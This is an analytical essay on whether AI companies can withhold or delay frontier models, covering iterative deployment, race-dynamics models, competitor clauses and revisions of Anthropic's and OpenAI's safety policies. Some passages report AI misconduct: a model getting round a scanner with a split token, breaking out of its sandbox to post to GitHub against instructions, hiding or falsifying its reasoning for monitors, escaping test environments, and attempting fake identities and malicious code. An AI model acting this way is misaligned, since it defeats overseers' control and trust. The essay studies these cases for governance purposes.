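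A company can also narrow the gap without releasing a model, by publishing test results or letting outsiders examine it. OpenAI said in November that it was bringing in independent researchers from METR and Apollo Research, another testing organisation, to assess its models. Outside assessment gives the public better information without giving everyone a dangerous tool, provided the researchers can publish what they find.

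### Which mistakes can a company learn from?

Iterative deployment is a form of trial and error, so it works best when the errors are small, visible and reversible. The split-token incident met all three conditions. The model was trying to get the answers to a problem, so little was at stake. Its comments and reasoning explicitly described getting round the scanner. OpenAI controlled access to the model, so it could pause all use while it worked on a fix.

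The same model also had an effect that OpenAI couldn't undo. During a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, it found a better way to lower the learning rate, which controls how much the small model changes at each step. OpenAI had told it to post results only on Slack, but it followed the contest's instructions, which called for a submission to GitHub, a public website for sharing code. It spent an hour finding a hole in its isolated environment, then uploaded its work. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen it. Six later record entries cited it, including one by Anthropic's Opus 4.7.

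The idea was harmless, and the contest benefited from it. If the model had uploaded a working method for breaking into a bank, closing the page would have been just as ineffective. A company that withdraws a model from its own servers can stop it from giving more answers, but it cannot take back answers people have already copied.

A model is even harder to control once its weights are published. Suppose a company publishes a model and a month later somebody finds a cheap way to remove its refusals to help with biological weapons. The company cannot pause or monitor the copies, and it may not know who is using them. It can improve the next model, but the old one will still work. The first visible sign of misuse could be an outbreak. GPT-2's weights were public too, so OpenAI's staged release protected people only from the versions it had not yet published.

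OpenAI acknowledges part of this problem, saying that anyone thinking of releasing a model's weights should consider how a malicious person could modify them, including by further training. Researchers can also learn things from open weights that they cannot learn from a closed model. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, values open weights because researchers can modify and study them more freely. That benefit may well be worth the loss of control for an ordinary model, but it is a poor reason to publish one that could help kill thousands of people.

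### Restricted release as a compromise

OpenAI anticipated in early 2025 that some models might be too risky for general release. It suggested limiting them to trusted users or constrained environments, or releasing only their outputs. Companies limited models to trusted users several times in 2026, including Mythos and GPT-5.6, which The Information reported went first to small groups of partners.

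A company can still learn a good deal from a restricted release. Partners use the model for real work, connect it to software the company has never seen and complain when a filter blocks a harmless request. The company can watch them closely and withdraw access if something goes wrong. It learns much less about rare faults. If a fault appears once in 100,000 sessions, and 300 partners run ten sessions each, there is only about a 3 per cent chance that any of them will see it. After a general release with a million sessions a day, the fault would appear about ten times a day, and customers would bear the consequences.

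Vetted users are also a poor guide to misuse, because vetting is supposed to screen out people who want to cause harm. A company can pay testers to imitate such people, but a few hundred testers are unlikely to think of everything that millions of users will try. And a small trial cannot show how a model affects schools, jobs or the number of scams.

Limiting early access to a model may leave out the people who need it most. A large bank with its own security team is an obvious choice for early access to a cyber model, while a small hospital or a volunteer who maintains widely used software is easier to overlook. Academics without a connection to the company may also have to wait. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, warned in June that restricting access to America's most advanced models could undercut the administration's AI strategy, according to Axios' *AI access fight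 divides Trump's tech allies* (2026).

Releasing a model's output but not the model works well when others can check the output. For example, a mathematician can verify a proof without having the model that found it. A large computer program is harder to check. A company that releases only finished work also decides which problems its model will work on.

### Should the strongest models stay inside?

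Mills reports that by November 2026, many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest models. The account draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates. Some insiders think the problem is fixable, others want to deploy future frontier models only internally, and some say the companies should stop training new models entirely. The sources are anonymous and Mills doesn't say how many staff hold each view, but these people have unusually direct knowledge of the models.

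Their concerns bear on whether a company can learn from its mistakes. As models become more capable, they get better at cheating to earn rewards in reinforcement learning, sometimes by bypassing safeguards. Researchers used to catch much of this by reading the reasoning a model wrote out before it acted. According to the sources, the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version for the people monitoring them. OpenAI could learn from the split token partly because the model didn't conceal what it was doing. If a model did conceal the same behaviour, people might not notice it during either internal use or a restricted release.

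Keeping a model inside the company prevents customers from misusing it, but the model can still act through the systems that staff connect it to. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) lists several cases from testing that did not require a general release. Anthropic and Meta reported that models had escaped their test environments, as OpenAI's had. Britain's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unauthorised actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during cyber tests, including attempts to create fake online identities and to insert malicious code into a public software project.

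Someone could also steal the unreleased model, and the company would probably use it to develop the next one. If it had a hidden fault, it might write flawed code or training data for its successor, and fewer outsiders would be able to notice. The company's private lead would also grow. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility starts in training.

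Mowshowitz therefore separates slowing the development of new models from withholding finished ones. OpenAI told Mills that its new safety requirements could slow releases, and Anthropic said it had delayed pretraining a recent model to allow for more security. Delaying training gives a company time to strengthen its defences before a dangerous model exists, whereas withholding a model from release does not if staff are already using it.

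## The case that no company can wait alone

A company that delays a model to finish its safeguards may lose its lead if rivals keep training and releasing models. Customers and attackers may also turn to models with weaker protection. Leaders of Anthropic and Google DeepMind made this argument in 2026, and OpenAI made a related one.

### The argument as the companies make it

In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), Anthropic gave this argument as its reason for dropping its promise to pause. It said that if one developer stopped to add protections while others carried on without them, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic said this situation had not happened yet but looked likely enough to prepare for, and it kept that passage in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (July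 2026).

Semafor reported in February that an Anthropic executive had told *Time* it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no single AI company could slow down without help from regulators.

In June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* applied the same reasoning to a complete halt in development. It said that one laboratory could stop immediately, but that this would achieve much less than a joint pause. Stopping alone would change which company led without starting the wider public deliberation that Anthropic thinks is missing. Anthropic expected to slow down or pause if the other leading developers did the same and everyone could verify it.

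OpenAI instead argued that week that no single company should decide the pace of AI, and that democratic governments must ultimately set the rules, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. This argument is about who has the right to decide, so it would apply even if a lone pause worked. Gibson (2026) reported in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* that the heads of several large AI companies had backed a general slowdown by mid-September. They were responding to Amodei (2026), who wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a coordinated slowdown would give developers time to work on safety without sacrificing commercial advantage.

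The companies claim that waiting hurts the company that waits and that it does not make the public safer. One claim could be true without the other. Whether the public gains depends on what rivals offer. Suppose two companies each have a model that could help someone break into a hospital's computers. If one company withholds its model and the other releases a well-protected one, the attacker has fewer options. If the other releases its model without protection, the attacker can use that one, and the delay achieves little. But waiting still prevents any accident that the company's own model would have caused. The claim about the public is therefore strongest when a rival's model is equally capable, easy to obtain and badly protected.

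### A race with one winner

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) turns the claim that no company can wait alone into a mathematical model. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

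Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At *e* = 0, a team does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1, it considers losing as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Suppose one of *n* teams cuts its safety by a small amount *ε*. Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of losing to a team with the same level of safety is worth *s* × *e*. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in that case the cut makes a disaster more likely by *ε*. The gain and the loss balance when

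*s* = *μ* / (*e* × *n*)

or at complete safety if this comes to more than 1. With two teams, *μ* = 1 and *e* = 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. With five teams it is 80 per cent. If there are two teams and the enmity between them falls to 0.5, both choose complete safety. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) builds on this model to study a promise to share extreme profits, which would make losing the race less painful.

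More information can make the race more dangerous. In the first example, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 per cent if each of the two teams learns its own capability, and stays at 67 per cent if each also learns the other's. When everyone's capability is public, the leading team in this model chooses a safety level equal to its margin over the next team, divided by *e*. At *e* = 1, a leader that is 0.2 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.2, while a leader that is a full point ahead can be completely safe.

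The model fits a single race to a decisive invention better than it fits today's AI market. Its teams choose once and cannot respond to one another. AI companies release models repeatedly, share the market and can change course when a rival speeds up.

### What later models changed

*To regulate or not* (2019) divided the race into rounds in which a company either pays for precautions and moves at normal speed, or skips them and moves faster. Each time a company skips them, its own risk of a setback grows. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) added the chance that customers find out a company has ignored safety, in which case they stop using its products and it earns nothing.

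In the race game in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), a careful company advances by 1 step per round and a careless one by 1.5. The race lasts at least five rounds and nine on average. A careless company always earns more in the current round, but each careless round adds to the risk that it will lose all its earnings and the prize for winning.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) includes a calculation for two companies that must each choose one policy for the whole race. The outcome depends on how likely a company that is always careless is to lose everything. If the chance is below about 52 per cent, both companies will be careless. Between 52 and 92 per cent, either both are careful or both are careless, and neither would gain by changing alone. Above 92 per cent, both are careful. The exact percentages come from the payoffs in this game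 and are not estimates for real companies.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) comes closest to the companies' argument. In its model, two firms care only about profit and choose at every moment how fast to develop, from zero to full speed. Safety research advances at a steady pace, slower than a firm at full speed. When the more capable firm gets ahead of safety research, it creates the risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits. The risk depends only on the more capable firm, so it stays the same if the firm behind stops. If the leader stops, the risk falls until its rival overtakes it.

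The outcome depends on a measure of the danger from racing, which can be called *λ*. Let *g* be the speed of safety research, with full-speed development set at 1. A firm's profit grows at rate *α* as its own capability rises and shrinks at rate *β* as its rival's rises. There are three ranges:

- If *λ* is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), both firms racing is an equilibrium, and two firms that start level cannot settle into a safe pace.
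- Between that value and (1 − *g*)*α*, both firms racing and both firms keeping to a safe pace are equilibria.
- Above (1 − *g*)*α*, keeping to a safe pace is still an equilibrium, but both firms always racing is not.

In one of their examples, *α* is 2, *β* is 1 and *g* is one half, so the boundaries are 0.5 and 1. They set *λ* at 0.9, where both outcomes are possible. The rival will race whatever happens, and the leader can either race or slow down until the rival catches up. Slowing down is worth 0.3396 to the leader and racing is worth 0.3448, so the leader earns about 1.5 per cent less by waiting alone. A firm that cares only about profit will race even for so small a difference, although both firms would earn more at a safe pace.

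Above the upper boundary, the companies' argument fails because a leader gains by slowing down briefly even if its rival never does. Avoiding some of the danger is worth more to the leader than keeping its full lead.

Fudenberg and Koh also find that secrecy makes restraint harder. A firm that can hide its progress until it deploys a model can race undetected and build a lead before its rival responds. In the middle range, the two can keep to a safe pace only if that delay is short enough, at least when the maximum danger is low enough. Armstrong and colleagues found that information increases risk, but their teams use it to decide how much risk to take in a single race, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's firms use it to notice when a rival speeds up.

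### A worked example

Suppose two companies each have a new model ready before its safeguards are. Each can wait or rush. The payoffs here are illustrative and stand for everything a company gets from one release cycle, with its own payoff first:

| | Rival waits | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Company waits | 10, 10 | 2, 14 |
| Company rushes | 14, 2 | 6, 6 |

If the rival waits, the company gets 14 by rushing and 10 by waiting. If the rival rushes, it gets 6 by rushing and 2 by waiting. Rushing is better in both cases, so in a single round both rush and get 6, although each would get 10 if both waited. This is a prisoner's dilemma, which is what Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls the companies' situation.

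The companies will meet again at the next release, however. Suppose each waits for as long as the other has always waited, and rushes for ever once the other has rushed. A company that rushes today gains 4 at once, because it gets 14 instead of 10. It then loses 4 in every later cycle, because it gets 6 instead of 10. Let *δ* be the weight it gives to the next cycle compared with this one. Waiting is at least as good as rushing if

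*δ* ≥ (14 − 10) / (14 − 6) = 0.5

If a company can hide its cheating for three cycles, it collects 14 three times before the other responds. The condition becomes *δ*³ ≥ 0.5, so *δ* must be at least 0.79. A company must therefore care much more about the future to keep the agreement.

Ordinary impatience is unlikely to push the weight that low. At an interest rate of 10 per cent a year, income one two-month cycle from now is worth about 98 per cent as much as income today. The weight falls much further if a company thinks the contest may end soon, or that it may run out of money before the next release. A company that sees an even chance that the next release will decide the contest, perhaps because the winning model could automate AI research, would have a weight of about 0.5. Companies that believe AI will soon improve itself therefore have more reason to slow down, but also find it harder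 to trust one another.

The payoffs so far don't include any harm a company suffers from its own lack of safeguards. Suppose an accident would also hurt the company that rushes, through lawsuits, lost customers or damage to its own systems, and that this cuts the payoff for rushing alone from 14 to 9. A company that expects its rival to wait now gets 10 by waiting and 9 by rushing, so it waits. If it expects its rival to rush, it still gets 6 by rushing and only 2 by waiting, so it rushes. The outcome where both companies wait is now stable, and the one where both rush is still stable.

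In this version a company needs to be at least 80 per cent sure that its rival will wait. At 80 per cent, waiting and rushing are both worth 8.4 on average. An accident would presumably also hurt the companies when both rush. If it cut each company's payoff in that case from 6 to 4, a company would need to be only 67 per cent sure. If it cut the payoff below 2, waiting would be best whatever the rival did.

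### What a delay costs

Roughly 40 per cent of the stock market is tied to expectations about AI, according to Axios. Anthropic raised $65 billion in May 2026 at a valuation of $965 billion, according to Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026). Investors who pay that price expect rapid growth, which puts pressure on any executive considering a delay. But these valuations reflect years of expected profits, and one late model puts only a small part of those profits at risk.

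A company that delays a model makes some sales later than planned and can also lose customers. Suppose a company sells $1 billion of AI services a week and expects a new model to raise its sales by 5 per cent. An eight-week delay would cost it $400 million in extra sales, at $50 million a week. If customers who account for 1 per cent of its existing sales also left for a year, it would lose another $520 million, or $2.6 billion if they accounted for 5 per cent. A company therefore has more to fear from customers who leave and stay away than from late sales.

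Customers who can easily switch to a rival can easily come back when the delayed model arrives. If the 1 per cent in the example left only for the eight weeks of the delay, the company would lose $80 million instead of $520 million. Long contracts signed with a rival, and researchers or investors losing confidence, would probably do more lasting damage.

In mid-2026, Anthropic had to suspend its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls (Fortune, 2026). It was still among the leading companies that autumn. This is only weak evidence that a company can wait without falling behind, because customers may forgive a suspension required by law more readily than one the company chose. The government was also restricting other advanced models at the time, so rivals may not have been free to take full advantage.

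### How far ahead are the leaders?

A company can hold back a model for two months and still be first only if its lead is longer than that. The lead among the top American companies looks small, since OpenAI and Anthropic launched new models on the same day in September. But both keep stronger models unreleased, so outsiders cannot tell how far ahead either is, and neither can be sure about the other.

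American companies may have a larger margin over Chinese developers than over each other. Anthropic argues that democracies have a substantial lead in computing power, which it calls the most important ingredient for building frontier models. With more chips, a leading American company could make up some of the ground it lost to a Chinese rival during a delay, but it would have no such advantage over an American rival with just as many chips.

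American companies and officials still fear that slowing down alone would let China take the lead, Axios reported. Holding back a model with better safeguards also protects the public only until attackers can get the same help from an open-weight model, which anyone can download.

### What safeguards cost

A company that does not delay can still fall behind if it adopts safeguards that its rivals skip. OpenAI's new monitoring system adds about 20 per cent to the computing power a model needs, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). Classifiers examine the model's internal activity at every token and are supposed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying behaviour. Since August, OpenAI has required this monitoring for all reinforcement learning on models at least as capable as one called Sol.

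With 20 per cent more computing to do, a ten-week training run would take twelve weeks on the same chips. A rival without the monitoring would finish two weeks earlier. OpenAI could avoid the delay by using more chips, but that would leave fewer for customers or other research. The delay or the loss of chips would also recur with every run, whereas a pause sets a company back once.

OpenAI accepted this burden without waiting for its rivals to do the same. It also paused about two weeks of reinforcement learning and put its largest training run on hold. Its chief scientist explained that it had not been monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face because it had underestimated what the model could do. The accident was OpenAI's own, so the company had reasons to act that did not depend on its rivals, as in the version of the worked example where a company that rushes alone gets 9. OpenAI's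 response counts against the broadest form of the argument, that competition prevents any company from accepting a burden alone, but it does not show whether OpenAI would accept a delay of several months before an accident.

### OpenAI's competitor clause

A competitor clause lets a company's obligations depend on what its rivals do. OpenAI wrote one into its 2025 framework for cases where another developer creates or releases a model with High or Critical abilities but without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It may then "adjust" the safeguards it requires for that kind of danger if it meets three conditions:

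- It judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's and shares information to support that claim.

The conditions make sense only if "adjust" means lowering OpenAI's requirements, though the word alone could also mean raising them. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the framework's announcement, gives the same conditions but mentions only rivals that release a model. The framework's wording is broader, since a rival could also trigger the clause by developing a model without releasing it.

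The weak point is the minimum, which requires only that OpenAI's safeguards remain more protective than the rival's. If OpenAI's safeguards scored 8 out of 10 and a careless rival's scored 2, OpenAI could in principle drop to 3 and still meet it. The condition about overall risk is meant to prevent this, but it becomes easier to meet as the rival's protections get worse. If an attacker can already get full help from the rival's model, OpenAI can argue that weakening its own filter adds little danger. Any other company with the same clause could make the same argument.

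Critics objected as soon as OpenAI published the clause. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the company, said it signaled a coming race to the bottom, according to *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025). Max Tegmark, who leads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on extreme risks, said such a race was already speeding up. Neither addressed the clause's conditions in the quoted remarks, though these conditions make it hard for OpenAI to use the clause quietly.

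Under another passage in the framework, which has fewer restrictions, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group also considers the existing risk from other companies' models when it decides whether a model's safeguards are good enough. This is part of the normal review, and OpenAI does not have to announce that a rival's release affected the result. A careless competitor could therefore influence a decision even if OpenAI never invoked the clause.

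### Anthropic's competitor clause

Anthropic's policy can require more of the company when its rivals behave better. The policy makes two firm promises to delay highly capable models, one for when Anthropic leads and one for when all its close competitors are careful, but its wording limits both promises.

When it is in the lead, Anthropic will delay only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". A rival can therefore end the delay by catching up, whether or not Anthropic has finished its safeguards. The promise also requires clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a similarly capable model, which is hard to get because rivals are secretive. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether it is in such a situation, and will then have to use its judgement.

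The promise to match careful competitors applies only if all of them are careful. If four out of five can show that their models are safe and the fifth cannot, the promise does not apply. And if two companies have this clause and neither has yet made a strong case for safety, neither has to wait, even though each might have waited if the other had done so first.

Anthropic promises only to strongly consider a pause when a careless rival is close behind, the situation that worries the companies most. In April it added to its policy that it might pause in situations the policy doesn't list, and it described that month's changes as mostly clarifications. Anthropic can also justify going ahead by arguing that its models add relatively little to the risks that other companies' models create anyway. If it relies on this argument when industry-wide risk is high, it must compare its models and protections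 with its competitors' in a published risk report. It must also explain the benefits of going ahead and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

OpenAI's clause can only lower standards, though it requires the company to do so publicly. Anthropic's clause can raise them, but mainly when its competitors are already careful or too far behind to matter. Anthropic's approach resembles that of a company in the second version of the worked example, which waits if it is confident that the other will. Anthropic requires strong evidence to be that confident, and someone has to provide the evidence first. Amodei's September offer to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic is one way for a company to do that without also having to stop.

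### Can caution pay for itself?

A company could wait alone without losing out if customers preferred careful suppliers. In the 2020 model with exposure, companies share the market in proportion to their speed, so a careless company that moves 1.5 times as fast as its careful rival gets 60 per cent of the market instead of half. If customers leave the careless company whenever they find out, a one-in-six chance of exposure would cancel that gain, leaving aside the cost of the precautions. Real customers would have to notice the lack of precautions, care about it and have a better supplier to switch to. Some would probably stay with the careless company because its model was cheaper or more capable.

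Anthropic is the best evidence that a company can be known for caution and still succeed commercially. It received the highest overall grade in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) and led in five of the six areas assessed. In April it restricted its Mythos Preview model to about 40 organisations instead of releasing it generally. This evidently did not drive investors away, since the May funding round made Anthropic the world's most valuable AI start-up, ahead of OpenAI.

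Anthropic had also taken a commercial risk for its principles earlier in the year by refusing to drop contract terms that barred the US military from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. The president told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the company said the government's restrictions would cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026. It completed the record-setting funding round about three months later.

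None of this proves that caution caused the success. Anthropic also had very capable models, and investors may have valued those and merely tolerated the restrictions. The safety grades are based on transparency, research and governance, which cost less than holding back a finished product for months. Fudan University's analysis is more critical. It treats Anthropic's reputation for safety as a brand that helps raise its valuation, and points out that the company released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 five days after calling for a way to pause the industry. The release was consistent with Anthropic's position that it would pause only if others did. But a company can use that position to justify every release as long as one serious rival continues, so there is good reason to ask for evidence that the rival would overtake it.

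A lone pause might also influence officials and customers, although Anthropic assumes it would mainly change who is in front. If a leading company stopped selling its best model and published the test results that had alarmed it, they might take the warning more seriously because the company had given up revenue to make it. They might also ignore it, and the company would have lost its lead for nothing. The race models above cannot show which would happen, because the companies in them already know how dangerous racing is and would learn nothing from a rival's pause.

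## The case that a company cannot bind itself, and the record of changed rules

A company able to wait alone might still not do so, because it can change the rule that requires it to wait. It sets the threshold, interprets the wording when a model comes close, judges whether its own safeguards are good enough, and can publish a new version of the rule if it dislikes the result. Critics think these powers leave the promise with little force once keeping it hurts the company.

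A company can avoid delaying a release just by how it interprets its own rules. OpenAI's standard for High models is that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review of the 2025 version, this wording could fit any level of danger, so it doesn't specify how much protection is enough. OpenAI's leaders can also reject the advice of the company's Safety Advisory Group, and the reviewer predicts that under pressure neither the group nor the board would stop them.

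The power to amend matters most, since a company can use it even on a rule with no loopholes. In Hubinger's case, obeying a rule costs $100 million once a model crosses the threshold. A company that can rewrite the rule will compare that sum with the damage from rewriting it, which might include bad press, resignations and less trust from regulators. If it values that damage at $30 million, it will keep promises that cost less than $30 million and amend the others. It also has a reason to amend early, because outsiders find it harder to point to the delay it has escaped when no particular model is waiting.

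### Did Anthropic promise to be bound?

Anthropic called its original policy a "public commitment" not to build or release a model that could cause a catastrophe unless protections kept the risk acceptable, but it reserved the right to revise the policy. When it dropped the promise to pause in February 2026, staff and critics disagreed about what it had originally promised.

Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), collects much of the argument. After the first version of the policy came out, a critic complained that Anthropic had not made clear when it would pause. Hubinger replied that the conditions were very clear and that the critic could not have read the policy. He quoted Anthropic's commitment to pause training or delay deployment whenever it could build larger models before it could follow the matching safety procedures.

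Oliver Habryka, a long-standing critic of Anthropic, says its employees told him on more than a dozen occasions that the policy bound them to the mast. Some told him they were aiming for protection against state-backed hackers and were ready to pause if they could not achieve it. The mast refers to the story of Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to one so that he could not steer towards the Sirens. This worked because the crew had orders to ignore him if he changed his mind. When Anthropic's leaders changed their minds about the policy, nobody outside the company had the power to stop them.

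Hubinger says he claimed only that the policy showed where the lines were, never that Anthropic would not move them. This reading is narrow but possible. Readers of the first version could learn what would trigger a pause, but not whether that version would still be in force when the trigger came. Mowshowitz finds the defence unconvincing because people who warned at the time that the lines might move were often met with scorn. He adds that Anthropic gained a great deal if its senior staff believed the promise was firm and repeated it in good faith.

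The account of the private conversations relies on Habryka's memory, and he says Karnofsky always described the policy as a weaker kind of commitment. But Williams and Freund conclude that Anthropic gave the impression of a binding promise and failed to correct it. Their conclusion is harder to dismiss than an opponent's complaint because they mostly accept Anthropic's reasons for the change.

After Hubinger predicted a substantial chance that the policy would force Anthropic to pause, Habryka also set up a prediction market on whether it ever would. By April 2026 the market's estimate was about zero, which was almost inevitable once Anthropic had removed the trigger for a pause.

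Mowshowitz sees a pattern in Anthropic's assurances. Employees had earlier reassured people that the company would not push forward the frontier of AI capabilities, and some people made career decisions on that basis. Anthropic later built leading models and said it had never promised not to. He thinks people should now treat new promises from the company as statements of intent.

### Who could hold a company to its word?

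Dave Karpf, a scholar of political communication, reaches a similar conclusion in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026). He accepts that Amodei is sincere but objects that his proposals for slowing AI would all benefit Anthropic, and that Anthropic can revise them when they get in its way. Karpf wants government to shape the rules because he thinks an industry that regulates itself will bend them towards profit, whatever its leaders intend.

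He applies this to Amodei's offer to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside some banks, but Karpf replies that banks accept supervisors because the law requires it and the fines are large. Pay is another problem, because Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000. If the evaluators earn a fifth of that, many will eventually apply for a job at the company they assess. If they earn as much, the money will probably come from people with a stake in the company. Karpf compares the evaluators to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before the energy company collapsed.

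The argument about pay proves less than he suggests, since bank supervisors also earn less than bankers and some later join banks. The larger difference is that supervisors have legal power. An evaluator without it can still publish. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that METR released a detailed report on the Hugging Face break-in in late August 2026, after OpenAI had asked it to investigate. But METR could write that report only because OpenAI gave it access.

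### The main changes

If the critics are right, companies should loosen their rules as thresholds approach, and especially where obedience would be expensive. The main changes since 2023 fit that prediction in part:

| Change | Was a threshold near? | Looser or tighter? | Announced? | Cost avoided or accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2, October 2024 | Anthropic applied ASL-3 seven months later | Looser, with a wider exception for careless rivals | Yes | Avoided a possible future pause |
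| Anthropic, version 2.2, May 2025 | Anthropic applied ASL-3 eight days later | Looser on theft by insiders | In a list of changes | Avoided more security work before a launch |
| Anthropic, version 3.0, February 2026 | Yes, models were close to several | Looser on pauses and future security, tighter on reporting | Yes, with reasons | Avoided safeguards it doubted it could build alone |
| Anthropic, later versions to 3.4, July 2026 | Yes | Little change | Yes | None that outsiders can see |
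| OpenAI, version 2, April 2025 | OpenAI's models neared High in biology by June | Mixed | Yes, but not every change | Avoided promised audits and some tests |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | Yes, Critical in cybersecurity | Tighter | Yes, with reasons | Accepted delays and extra computing costs |

A company may have good reasons to loosen a rule when its models approach a threshold, because that is also when it learns the most about whether the rule makes sense. A change made at that point deserves closer scrutiny, but its timing does not show whether it was justified.

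### Anthropic's policy before version 3

The 2023 policy already allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a clearly bad actor was racing so recklessly that a global catastrophe was likely and AI could help to prevent it. In the second version, Anthropic widened this exception to cover any developer that had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund point out that this made all of Anthropic's commitments conditional in principle. The change attracted little attention because no model had yet reached ASL-3, and Anthropic had nothing on the market that the old wording would have delayed.

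The amendment of 14 May 2025 came much closer to a launch, eight days before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3 protections. Until then, the ASL-3 security standard had covered theft by most employees. Version 2.2 excluded any insider who had, or could request, lasting access to the systems that process model weights. Defending against such people is difficult, since some engineers need that access to do their jobs, and the standard had never covered the most capable state attackers either. But Anthropic had known about both difficulties when it wrote the standard, and it changed the wording in the last days before it had to comply. Mowshowitz regards silent changes just before a release as the worst kind. Anthropic did list this one among the policy's revisions, though few readers would have noticed it there.

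Another early promise lapsed without any clear moment of breach. Hubinger had cited a commitment to work out, by the time Anthropic reached ASL-3, what conditions would halt development beyond it. Anthropic reached ASL-3 in May 2025. Its policy referred to the next level's standards by name until version 3.0, when Anthropic removed them. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic had never clearly defined those standards. Leaving a rule undefined is another way for a company to avoid being constrained by it, because there is nothing specific to break.

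### What version 3 removed

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic revised its policy, removing the language that implied it would pause if it could not keep risks acceptable. The old policy set requirements for two levels beyond current models, and the new one covers only the next level. The company also moved protection against theft by states from its own commitments to its recommendations for the whole industry. Karnofsky had seen no way to meet that standard in time without a long pause.

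Anthropic also raised the point at which automated AI research triggers extra duties. Under the old rule, a model reached the lower of two thresholds if it could do all the work of an entry-level, remote Anthropic researcher. Anthropic then had to produce an "affirmative case", a written argument that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. Version 3.0 has one threshold, which a model reaches if it can compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 rate, into one year. A model that could replace every junior researcher but speed up the field by only 50% would have required an affirmative case under the old rule, but it would not reach the new threshold. Anthropic still recommends that the industry produce a strong argument at the new threshold.

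In version 3.0, Anthropic dropped nuclear and radiological weapons from its list of risks. It also removed its references to cyber operations, which it had been assessing without a formal threshold. It explained neither change, though Williams and Freund guess that Anthropic had come to think these risks unlikely to end in catastrophe. Version 3.0 therefore had no cyber threshold that required Anthropic to restrict Mythos Preview, but the company restricted the model anyway two months later. Mowshowitz puts more hope in a company taking a particular stand now than in its promise to take one later, and the Mythos decision fits that view.

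### The defence of the change

Anthropic's main defence is that it wrote the 2023 rules before anyone could describe the technology they would cover. As the company explained when it released version 3.0, language models were then essentially chat programs. By 2026 they could browse the web, run code and carry out long tasks on their own. Anthropic could have kept its old promise by defining the higher levels so loosely that it would always comply. It said this would have undermined the spirit of the policy, and that it preferred to change the rule openly before its models reached those levels. Sam Bowman, an Anthropic researcher quoted by Mowshowitz, added that the company had misjudged how favourable politics would be by this point.

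Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about version 3.0 but became more positive as they studied it. They think Anthropic had three options. It could have kept the promise and paused, but then it would have fallen behind. It could have kept the promise and used the exception for careless rivals, which would have given it a reason to call the added risk small even when it was not. Or it could have dropped the promise and explained why. They prefer the third option because they think honesty about constraints is better than a commitment nobody will follow.

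They also report that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so could force a very expensive response or a pause. Lighter consequences make an honest finding easier. This is the best argument for loosening the rule, because a threshold is useless if the company never admits that a model has reached it. But the argument holds only if severe consequences would have distorted the company's judgement, which is much of what the critics claim.

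Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could also have made less drastic commitments, such as promising a minimum number of staff or amount of money for its safety goals, or requiring the board to approve any deployment above a given level of capability. It could also have promised a short, fixed delay, such as 30 days after a model reaches a threshold, whatever its rivals did. A company can estimate in advance what it will have to give up to keep such promises, so it is less likely to find later that it cannot keep them.

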